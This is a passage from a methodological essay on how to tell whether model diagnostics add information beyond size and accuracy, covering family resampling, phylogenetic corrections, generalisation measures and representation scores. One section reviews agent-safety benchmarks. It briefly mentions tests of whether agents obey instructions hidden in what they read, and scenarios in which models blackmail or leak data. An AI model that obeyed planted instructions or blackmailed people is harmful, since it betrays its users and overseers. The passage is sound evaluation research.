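For a correlation, shared ancestry reduces the effective sample size only if it affects both variables, so $\rho$ becomes the product of their intraclass correlations, measured after adjusting for the controls. Suppose a panel has 24 models, four from each of six developers, and half of the remaining variance in both the diagnostic and the outcome lies between developers. Then $\rho$ is 0.25, and the 24 models carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. With two controls, the smallest detectable partial correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.74.

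The formula also shows that adding models from new developers helps more than adding models from developers already in the panel. On the same assumptions, 32 models from eight developers are equivalent to 18 independent ones. Doubling the number of models from each developer raises that to 23, while doubling the number of developers raises it to 37.

Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond to present conditions so fast that ancestry no longer affects them. A property determined entirely by the last stage of training might qualify, but benchmark performance doesn't seem to. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted which benchmark questions language models get right, using data on up to 2,934 models. Adding information about which models descended from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to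 10 percentage points.

### Refit, resample or shuffle by family

The simplest check is to leave out one family at a time and refit both regressions. If the increment comes from one family, it will shrink sharply without it. For example, in their study of translated exams, Thellmann and colleagues found that the increment for the Danish citizenship test was no longer significant without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. They treat these refits as a check on stability, not as 17 separate tests.

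An estimate can also lose significance just because the panel is smaller, so the range of estimates is more informative than the p-values. Passing the check doesn't solve the dependence problem either, because each refit still counts models from the same family as separate observations. For example, four families of ten near-identical models could have averages that correlate at 0.9 by luck. With only four points, two unrelated variables correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, 10% of the time. Removing any one family leaves 30 models in three clusters. These may well still fall close to a line, in which case the regression will give a tiny p-value.

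Resampling whole families deals with this more directly. With eight developers, it works as follows.

1. Draw eight developers at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the models of each developer drawn, as many times as the developer was drawn.
3. Recompute the partial correlation.
4. Repeat, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

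There are only 6,435 different draws of this kind, so a computer can go through all of them. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on the mix of developers. But an average draw contains only about five different developers, and intervals from so few groups tend to be too narrow. Resampling also can't reveal a habit that all eight developers share but a ninth doesn't.

A researcher can also run a shuffling test within each developer's models. The researcher first subtracts what the controls predict from both the diagnostic and the outcome, then shuffles the diagnostic's remaining values among models from the same developer thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. Differences between developers stay the same in every shuffle, so they can't produce a significant result.

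With this protection, developers with one model contribute nothing to the test, and eight developers with two models each allow only 256 arrangements. A diagnostic that mainly reflects company-wide practice, such as a strict policy on safety training, would fail the test even though it could help a customer choose between companies. Someone choosing among one company's models needs a diagnostic that is informative within a family, so which result matters should depend on the intended use.

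The strictest option is to average each developer's models into a single point. With eight developers and one control, a partial correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be significant, and the true correlation has to be 0.89 for the test to have 80% power. This fairly reflects how much can be learned about developers in general from eight of them, though few researchers would accept such a weak test.

Cross-validation also has to account for related models. If a model's siblings are in the training folds, the regression can predict well from family membership. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) held out whole families for this reason when predicting benchmark scores from the similarity of models' outputs. Its predictions still correlated with the real scores at 0.68 on average.

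### Which models are related?

All of these methods need a list of families, and the developer's name is only a first guess at which family a model belongs to. Yax and colleagues compared how 111 open and 45 closed models continue short snippets of mathematics and code. The models mostly grouped into their known families, but OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different organisations. All three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages.

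Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lets people record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees from 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. But *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the records are voluntary and nobody checks them.

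Several groups have therefore tried to work out ancestry from the models themselves. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*LLM DNA*, 2025) used the written answers of 305 models from 153 organisations to build a tree, and found relationships that nobody had documented. Ogawa and colleagues inferred ancestry by checking which fine-tuning examples each model predicts unusually well. In trees of seven models, they identified the right parent 74% of the time, against about 17% by chance, though they had to know the fine-tuning tasks and have the examples.

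Access to the weights can provide stronger evidence of which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that shared a starting point. The test ignores training data by design, so two models trained from scratch on the same text would pass as independent, although their scores might be closely related.

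If the whole tree were known, a researcher could use Felsenstein's method of independent contrasts. Two models fine-tuned from the same base differ only because of what happened after they split. The researcher subtracts one sibling's diagnostic from the other's, does the same for the outcome, and divides each difference by the amount of change expected since the split. The researcher then replaces the two siblings with a weighted average of their values and repeats these steps down the tree. A tree with $n$ tips yields $n-1$ independent differences for each variable, and correlating the diagnostic differences with the outcome differences gives a valid test.

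That test depends on the right tree, the right branch lengths and a correct model of how traits change. *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods* warns that biologists often check these assumptions inadequately. These assumptions can determine the result. In *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, a comparison of 29 species, a measure based on population size and mutation rate explained 64% of the variance in genome size when the regression ignored ancestry. The standard correction for ancestry reduced that to between 0% and 9%. With a different model of evolution, the figure was either 4% or more than 60%, depending on the branch lengths.

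Language models fit the assumptions worse than species do. Their ancestors are often still in the panel, and developers can merge two models into one, which gives it two parents. The standard model of random drift also implies that a model should resemble its parent more than its siblings, because siblings have each drifted separately. Laufer and colleagues found the opposite among fine-tuned models, which suggests that they tend to change in the same direction. (They compared the models' tags and descriptions, not their behaviour.)

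A cruder method needs only part of the tree. Felsenstein credits a student with the idea of comparing pairs of close relatives, such as a pair of seals and a pair of bats, as long as no two pairs overlap in ancestry. For AI models, the researcher would take two siblings from each of several families and count how often the one with the higher diagnostic also has the better outcome. A significant result requires at least six pairs, and with six, all must agree ($p = 0.03$). Seven agreements out of eight are not quite enough ($p = 0.07$).

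Linguists often give each language family its own average in the regression instead. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that this captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the structure inside families. Model families have such structure too, since two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 resemble each other more than either resembles Llama 2. For a panel of 30 models, it is probably enough to run the analysis twice, grouping models once by developer and once by base model, and to report both results.

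### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into most of these difficulties. They asked whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents, models that act through software tools, could replace one another when a developer chooses a model. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the researchers reversed its scores so that higher means safer.

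They tested up to 22 models from nine developers. Eighteen had usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five had scores on AgentDojo, too few to analyse.

R-Judge's official score has a high chance baseline. It gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all of them could partly distinguish unsafe records from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly used specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels safe. They repeated the main analyses with other versions of the score because a model that always answered "safe" would have perfect specificity.

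With the first seven models, specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64, which made it look as if models that avoid false alarms are more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction a quarter of the time, about what chance predicts for two unrelated scores. The 18-model correlation is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

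To test whether the diagnostic added anything, Wang and colleagues controlled for the average of each model's standardised results on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They measured both results themselves, using the same procedure for every model. They chose three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success at 40 retail tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests in a chat. The table gives the partial correlations, based on 19 to 21 models, with 95% intervals calculated by resampling developers rather than individual models.

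| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (specificity) | −0.09 (−0.62 to 0.41) | 0.37 (−0.16 to 0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to 0.56) |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 (−0.28 to 0.62) | 0.28 (−0.30 to 0.57) | 0.21 (−0.36 to 0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to 0.23) | 0.13 (−0.39 to 0.59) | 0.72 (0.17 to 0.97) |

The control had a correlation of 0.60 with task success, and Wang and colleagues detected no increment from any of the safety scores. The intervals are so wide that useful increments remain possible. They calculate that 18 models gave them 80% power only for correlations of about 0.62, and a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, so they don't conclude that the safety scores are unrelated to task success.

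The 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and refusing harmful requests is the only clear evidence in the table of a diagnostic adding anything beyond size and accuracy. Treating the 19 models as independent would give an interval of about 0.38 to 0.89. Resampling developers widens it to 0.17 to 0.97, so AgentHarm might explain as little as 3% of the remaining variance or nearly all of it.

Wang and colleagues call this result convergent evidence, in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because both tests score whether a model complies with harmful requests, one with an agent that has tools and the other in a chat. The correlation is a reason to believe that each test measures such compliance, but it isn't evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general. AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. Adding AgentHarm to MMLU and GPQA does improve predictions of refusals,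 but a developer who cares about refusals could run the chat test instead.

They also looked for less interesting explanations. Grader bias was possible because OpenAI models graded both tests, but a different grader gave almost the same chat scores, and replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini only lowered the partial correlation to 0.67. A general habit of refusing probably isn't the cause, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests.

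Missing data are a bigger worry. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. The partial correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores Wang and colleagues filled in for them, but if both had scored 0.90, the interval by developer would have run from −0.22 to 0.90, which includes zero.

Adding models weakened some of the other early results. The partial correlation between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.41 among the 18 models with complete data, but fell to 0.23 when the researchers extended the analysis to 25. They had decided to continue with R-Judge only if the correlation stayed above 0.30, so they stopped. That was a reasonable way to save effort, but 25 models are too few to show that R-Judge adds nothing.

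They then expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers. They measured capability and the two safety outcomes on the new models but not the benchmarks or task success, so the 0.72 remains untested on them. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. Before collecting the last batch, they had predicted that the correlation would be between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell within that range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to 0.22, which includes −0.44. They therefore couldn't establish that the correlation had changed, even with almost twice as many models.

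Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, which limits what the larger panel can show. Seven developers had at least three models each, for a total of 33. Among these models, after accounting for capability, the developer explained about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and about 57% in refusing harmful requests. If a diagnostic clustered by developer as strongly as refusals do, the 33 models would provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. With one control variable, the smallest partial correlation a test could reliably detect would then rise from 0.48 to 0.69.

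## Compare models of equal size, and run experiments

A regression removes the effect of size only if the researcher specifies the form of that effect correctly, as the example of a curved size effect showed. Comparing only models of equal size avoids this problem, because size then affects every model equally, whatever form the effect takes. But models of equal size are scarce, so researchers often have to train their own.

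The longest record of such comparisons comes from the search for measures that predict *generalisation*, how well a network does on data it hasn't seen. Theorists have proposed dozens of these measures, mostly computed from a trained network's weights and its training data. The quantity to be predicted is usually the *generalisation gap*, training accuracy minus test accuracy.

### Change one setting at a time

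Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each ($3^7 = 2187$). Two of the settings, depth and width, determine a network's size. The other five (batch size, dropout, learning rate, weight decay and optimiser) affect only how it trains. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone would have predicted the gap between training and test accuracy.

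They first scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of pairs of networks that the measure and the gap put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then computed a stricter score, $\Psi$:

1. Take the three networks that differ in only one setting, such as dropout, and compute $\tau$ for those three.
2. Repeat for all 729 combinations of the other six settings, and average the results to get $\psi_i$ for setting $i$.
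3. Average over the seven settings:

$$\Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i$$

To show why this matters, they considered a measure that detects depth perfectly but ranks networks of equal depth at random. Its $\tau$ would be a respectable 0.362, because two thirds of all pairs differ in depth, but its $\Psi$ would be only 0.11.

The five training settings are the most informative for testing what a measure adds beyond size, because networks that differ only in one of them have the same number of parameters. The "equal size" column below averages $\psi_i$ over those five settings. A positive value means that networks with a higher measure have a larger gap, as the theories predict.

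| Measure | All pairs ($\tau$) | Only depth varies | Equal size | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.18 | −0.91 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (how much the layers can stretch their inputs) | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.55 | −0.34 |
| Fisher–Rao metric | 0.08 | −0.55 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Path norm (weights multiplied along each path through the network) | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
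| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness (how small a change to the weights ruins the fit) | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

For all seven settings, the networks that the spectral bound rated as worse tended to generalise better. The path norm did well overall, but largely because it tracked depth. The Fisher–Rao metric, by contrast, looked useless over all pairs because its errors on depth cancelled out its moderate success at equal size. A researcher who checked only the overall correlation would have rejected it.

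Sharpness did best, with a $\Psi$ slightly higher than the 0.49 for a ranking by the true gap with random noise of two percentage points added. But the matching on training loss was imperfect, and the tiny remaining differences had a $\tau$ of 0.15 with the gap, higher than the Fisher–Rao metric's.

Jiang and colleagues also used *conditional mutual information*, which makes no assumption about direction. For a pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which has the higher measure and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. Let $U_S$ be the values of a chosen set $S$ of settings. The score is

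$$\hat{I} = \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap, and $I$ is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the measure is known. The result runs from 0 (the measure is uninformative) to 1 (it determines the order). They computed it for every set of up to two settings and kept the lowest value.

Parameter count scored 0.00, as it should, because depth and width together determine it. Sharpness again scored highest, but only 0.054. If both orders are equally likely, a measure would get that score by ranking about 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The spectral bound scored 0.036, ahead of the path norm's 0.024, because a measure that consistently ranks pairs in the wrong order is still informative.

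### Averages can hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory that explains generalisation should hold throughout its scope, and that a good average can hide settings in which a measure is always wrong. They also pointed out that the mutual information test fixes two of seven settings, so the other five can still confound the result. Fixing all seven would leave nothing to compare.

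They trained ten networks, each with a different random seed, for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers). An *environment* consists of two combinations that differ in one setting, such as depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal. Pairing the ten networks on each side gives 100 comparisons. In environment $e$, the sign error of a measure $C$ for the gap $G$ is

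$$\mathrm{SE}(e, C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \operatorname{sgn}(G' - G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C' - C)\big]$$

where the primes mark the second network of each pair. This is the share of comparisons in which the measure picks the wrong network, so a measure that gets 80 of 100 right has a sign error of 0.2. The robust sign error is the largest value over all environments.

Before scoring, they removed comparisons in which the difference in gap could easily be noise from the finite test set. Width hardly affected the gap, so only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width remained. Jiang and colleagues did not filter this way, so many of their width comparisons may have been close to random.

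All 24 measures had a robust sign error of 1, meaning that each was wrong in every comparison in at least one environment. Most correctly predicted the effect of more training data, though some bounds built from weight norms occasionally rose with more data while the gap shrank. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average, although the path norm had ranked depths almost perfectly in the earlier study. Dziugaite and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of networks, since most of the earlier ones used dropout and theirs didn't. On SVHN, the path norm predicted the effect of depth correctly in every environment.

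The worst case is a harsh criterion, because a measure that succeeds in 95% of environments gets the same score as one that fails in all of them, and testing more environments can never improve the score. That is fair for a theory that claims to explain generalisation, but someone who wants help choosing a network would learn more from the 90th percentile of the sign errors, which the study also reports. The 24 measures also left out the version of sharpness that had done best for Jiang and colleagues, and included only related versions that average over random changes to the weights.

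### When a trend reverses within groups

A *Simpson's paradox* occurs when a trend in a whole dataset disappears or reverses within each subgroup. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found one among about 150 networks that the organisers of a 2020 contest had released for testing generalisation measures. The networks came in groups of fixed depth, and within a group they differed mainly in batch size, dropout and weight decay.

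They compared two scores that need only the weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and $N$ rows, both start from the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W/N$, which show how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. With $L$ layers, the scores are

$$\text{LogSpectralNorm} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log_{10}\lambda_l^{\max} \qquad\quad \text{Alpha} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l$$

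LogSpectralNorm measures scale, because it depends on the largest eigenvalue in each layer. Alpha measures the shape of the upper tail, where the density of eigenvalues falls off roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha_l}$, so a larger exponent means that big eigenvalues are rarer. Making all the weights ten times larger would add 2 to LogSpectralNorm and leave Alpha unchanged. In theory, lower is better for both.

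Here is an invented example with six networks:

| Depth | LogSpectralNorm | Alpha | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 80% |
| 7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 82% |
| 7 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 84% |
| 13 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 90% |
| 13 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 92% |
| 13 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 94% |

Over all six networks, LogSpectralNorm has a correlation of −0.89 with accuracy, as the theory predicts, but within each of the two depths the correlation is +1. Alpha's correlation with accuracy also changes sign, from +0.81 overall to −1 within each depth. The overall correlations arise mostly because the deeper networks are more accurate and happen to have a lower norm and a higher Alpha.

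The contest networks trained on SVHN followed this pattern less clearly. Within the four groups, rank correlations with test accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.60 for LogSpectralNorm and from −0.25 to −0.87 for Alpha. Both trends reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, but neither reversed for the networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Someone choosing a depth could use the pooled trend, but someone tuning a network of fixed depth needs the trend within groups. The trend within groups is also the one that matters for claiming that a diagnostic adds something beyond size. The pooled SVHN trend compares only four groups, with depths of 7, 10, 10 and 13 layers, so it could easily have been different with other groups, as with Felsenstein's two clusters of species.

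The result for Alpha also needs an independent test, because Martin and Mahoney developed the theory behind it and introduced Alpha as a quality score in this paper after a preliminary look at the same data. They favour a combined score, AlphaHat, which multiplies each layer's $\alpha_l$ by its $\log_{10}\lambda_l^{\max}$ before averaging. AlphaHat removed the reversal in the SVHN networks, but its rank correlation with accuracy, which should be negative, averaged 0.11 within the six CIFAR-10 groups and was 0.70 in one of them.

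### Where the search stands

More recent work suggests that even the better measures are unstable. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and changed one training setting at a time. With the common optimiser SGD, the path norm started at around $10^5$ for small training sets and fell steadily as they added data. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered the path norm to around $10^{-1}$ and made it rise and fall as they added data. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above $10^5$ again. The test error hardly changed across these three setups.

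A measure based on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of a network with randomly perturbed weights, was steadier. But it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits as for CIFAR-10, which is much harder to learn.

Zhang and Louis propose checking how much a measure varies among training runs with nearly equal test error, after subtracting the variation that random seeds cause. Path norms and several PAC-Bayes measures varied a lot. Parameter count was stable, but stability is not enough, since a measure that never changes between runs can't help to choose among them.

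They consider the objection that optimisers affect generalisation, so a good measure should respond to them, but reply that it should respond only when the network's predictions change. They prefer a bound based on the probability that an architecture with random weights fits the training data. This bound tracked dataset difficulty well, but it doesn't depend on the optimiser or learning rate. It therefore can't distinguish networks that differ only in how they were trained, which are the ones an equal-size comparison uses.

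### Networks that match on size and accuracy

A stricter comparison holds accuracy nearly constant as well. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in a network's ordinary behaviour that it would perform poorly on new kinds of image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, using four learning rates, four weight decays and three random seeds for each architecture and optimiser. All the networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%.

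They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last internal layer to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which the network had seen in training. The outcome was the classifier's accuracy, which varied widely even among networks with similar accuracy on the original task.

Their main diagnostic treats the images of one class as a cloud of points in the last internal layer. Project $P$ such clouds at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, and let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number at which flat boundaries can still separate them at least half of the time. Then

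$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{u\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

$D$ is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, counting mainly the points that matter for separating the classes. $R$ is the spread of each cloud relative to its centre, and $u$ (utility) is low when the network has squeezed the clouds without making them easier to separate. A small $D$ makes the original classes easier to tell apart. But Chou and colleagues found that networks with a small $D$ did worse on new classes, and they suggest these networks rely on too few features.

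In a conference poster, Chou and colleagues report the correlations separately for each architecture and optimiser, so size is constant within each row. They don't control for test accuracy, but we can calculate the minimum the diagnostic adds from their numbers. Adding a predictor never lowers $R^2$, so the increase in $R^2$ over accuracy alone is at least the diagnostic's squared correlation minus that of accuracy.

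| Architecture | Optimiser | Correlation with test accuracy | Correlation with effective dimension | Minimum increment in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | SGD | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | SGD | −0.96 | 0.94 | 0 |
| MobileNet | SGD | −0.89 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| EfficientNetB0 | SGD | −0.53 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DenseNet121 | SGD | −0.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| ResNet18 | AdamW | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
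| VGG19 | AdamW | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| MobileNet | AdamW | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| EfficientNetB0 | AdamW | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| DenseNet121 | AdamW | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

This is unusually good evidence of an increment. In eight of the ten rows, effective dimension explains at least 23% of the variance beyond what accuracy explains, and no row has more than 48 networks that differ in anything but training. (With so few networks, the exact values are uncertain.)

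Chou and colleagues call accuracy a weak and inconsistent predictor. It was inconsistent, but in the VGG19 networks trained with SGD it was a slightly stronger predictor than effective dimension, with the more accurate networks doing worse on new classes. Effective dimension has the practical advantage that its sign was the same in every row, so a user wouldn't first have to find out which way to read it.

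The advantage depends on the outcome being predicted. When the networks were tested on corrupted versions of the original images instead of new classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

### Pairs of published models

Chou and colleagues also tried the idea on models that were already trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for many image networks. Both sets use the same architecture, so each pair is exactly equal in size, but v2 always has higher accuracy on ImageNet. For one network, RegNet X 1.6GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% with v1 to 79.7% with v2, while effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2. Accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 54.0% to 40.5%.

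They compared pairs of weights for 20 architectures on nine new datasets, predicting that the weights with higher effective dimension and utility would do better. The paper's table gives a clear prediction for 14 pairs, and these predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). They report that choosing the more accurate weights was right 37% of the time, but that figure appears to cover all 20 architectures. Based on their table, it was right in only about 32% of the same 126 comparisons.

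Always choosing v1, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The diagnostic favoured v1 in 13 of the 14 pairs, and its seven extra successes all come from the other pair, a Wide ResNet for which it correctly favoured v2. It did poorly on the two largest vision transformers, with one and four correct predictions out of nine each. The pairs therefore show that newer training recipes often transfer worse and usually lower the effective dimension, but they are weak evidence that the diagnostic can tell good recipes from bad ones.

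A researcher who has no such ready-made pairs can form them from a panel:

1. Set tolerances before looking at the outcome, for example parameter counts within 10% and accuracies within one percentage point.
2. Pair the models that meet them, using each model once and, where possible, pairing within a family.
3. Count how often the model with the better diagnostic also has the better outcome.
4. Repeat with tighter tolerances, since differences inside the tolerance can still matter.

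Matching models on a noisy accuracy score doesn't ensure that their true accuracies match. Suppose older models average 60% on a benchmark and newer ones 80%, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8 within each group. If an older and a newer model both score 70%, the older one was probably lucky and the newer one unlucky. The best estimates of their true accuracies are $60 + 0.8 \times 10 = 68\%$ and $80 - 0.8 \times 10 = 72\%$. A diagnostic that only distinguished old models from new would predict that four-point difference.

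### Change the property itself

Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the diagnosed property affects performance. Chou and colleagues' networks varied in learning rate and weight decay, either of which could have changed both the effective dimension and the accuracy on new classes. Regression and matching can't rule out a common cause that nobody measured, but an experiment can if the researcher randomly assigns some networks a high value of the diagnosed property and keeps everything else the same.

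Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier, which assigns an input $x$ to a class by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Standard bounds on its error grow with the length of $w$. Across training runs, that length may predict the error well, because the training rule produces a longer $w$ when the data are harder to separate. But multiplying $w$ by ten after training changes no predictions, so changing the length alone has no effect on the error.

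Zhang and Louis do something similar with deep networks, many of which contain normalisation layers that cancel the scale of the weights before them. They prove that, in such a network, training with a constant learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially rising learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. The weights can become enormous while size, accuracy and every prediction stay the same, so any score that grows with the raw weights will rise even though the model behaves identically. Jiang and colleagues had guarded against a related problem by merging each normalisation layer into the preceding layer before computing their measures.

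This intervention is tightly controlled, but it leaves every output unchanged, so it can't change the outcome either. It can show that a score responds to something irrelevant, but not that a property matters. To show that a property matters, the researcher has to change what the network computes.

One way to change a diagnostic experimentally is to add it to the training objective as a penalty or reward, but Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on this. The extra term can make training harder, and if the diagnostic then doesn't move, the experiment can't show its effect. The optimiser may also control the property already, in which case adding a penalty makes no difference even if the property is important. A penalty also rarely changes only the diagnostic. If it changes accuracy too, researchers can't simply discard the runs in which accuracy moved, because selecting on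 something the intervention affects can create bias, as with the released models in the collider example.

A reasonable experiment on effective dimension would go as follows.

1. Fix the architecture, the data and the training loss at which to stop.
2. Assign random seeds to three conditions: a term that raises effective dimension, one that lowers it, and a sham term that disturbs training about as much without targeting it.
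3. Check that the diagnostic moved as intended, and report what happened to test accuracy in every run.
4. Compare accuracy on new classes between the conditions.

Chou and colleagues list interventions of this kind as future work. Size, test accuracy and the training recipe could not explain a result in which accuracy on new classes rose and fell with effective dimension while test accuracy stayed level and the sham term had no effect. The added terms might still have changed some other property along with the dimension, so changing the dimension by a second method would strengthen the case. If the dimension changed and accuracy on new classes didn't, the score could still help people choose between networks, but it would not work as a training target.

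## Interpretability and representation scores put to the test

In 2026, several groups tested interpretability and representation scores against some of the controls described so far. A few scores kept most of their predictive power, and others lost it. No group ran every check, so the value of each result depends on which checks the group skipped.

### Intrinsic dimension in 255 vision models

People who need a vision model for a new task often take a published one, freeze its weights and train a small classifier on its outputs. Trying every candidate requires labelled images, so researchers have proposed scores that need only unlabelled ones. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested seven such scores on 260 models against the accuracy of a linear classifier on six image datasets.

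The most reliable score was *intrinsic dimension*, roughly how many numbers it takes to say where an image's representation lies, even if the representations lie on a curved surface. For each image $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. In a space with many dimensions, neighbours tend to be almost equally far away, so $\mu_i$ is close to 1. If the points are evenly spread over short distances, $\mu_i$ has the density $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$ in $d$ dimensions, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ images is

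$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

The estimate is about 20 if the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the first, and about 10 if it is typically 10% farther away.

Models with a lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate. Arputharaj and colleagues found parameter counts for 255 of the models and recomputed the rank correlations with log parameters held fixed:

| Dataset | Correlation with accuracy | After controlling for size |
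|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | −0.43 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | −0.02 |

The link also stayed significant on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, so intrinsic dimension passed the size control on five of the six datasets.

The study used accuracy as the outcome, so it did not control for accuracy. For most of the datasets, it could have controlled for ImageNet accuracy, which developers usually publish for vision models. Someone choosing a model to identify flowers would want to know whether intrinsic dimension adds anything beyond size and ImageNet accuracy, and nobody has tested that. The −0.67 is the largest partial correlation in the table but probably the least useful, because the accuracy being predicted is easy to look up.

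The models are also related. The main analysis allowed for this by resampling groups of similar models, but the p-values for the partial correlations are about what 255 independent models would give. If the effective number of independent models were below about 90, the Food-101 result would no longer be significant. Among the 64 ResNets, the score had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six datasets.

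RankMe, an effective rank much like the one behind Diff-eRank, had the opposite pattern. On CIFAR-100, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.24 across all models, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of four architectures. Much of the correlation within architectures probably comes from width, because effective rank tends to grow with a model's width. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by width, the four correlations fell to 0.27, 0.11, −0.42 and −0.54. Dividing by width can overcorrect, because effective rank sometimes grew more slowly than width in their simulations. A partial correlation controlling for log width would be a fairer test.

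Another score, the condition number, failed because its correlation with accuracy depended on the classifier used. The condition number compares a representation's largest and smallest singular values, and it correlated at 0.33 with CIFAR-100 accuracy under a least-squares classifier. But it also directly affects how well a least-squares classifier can be fitted. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, the correlation dropped to 0.04. The correlation for intrinsic dimension hardly changed (−0.60 and −0.55), so measuring the outcome in a second way distinguished the two scores with little extra work.

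These results seem to contradict Chou and colleagues, whose networks did better on new classes when their effective dimension was *higher*, but the two studies measured dimension on different data. Chou and colleagues used the classes the networks had trained on, while Arputharaj and colleagues used the new dataset. A representation could plausibly have a high dimension on familiar images and a low one on unfamiliar images.

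### Predicting whether steering will work

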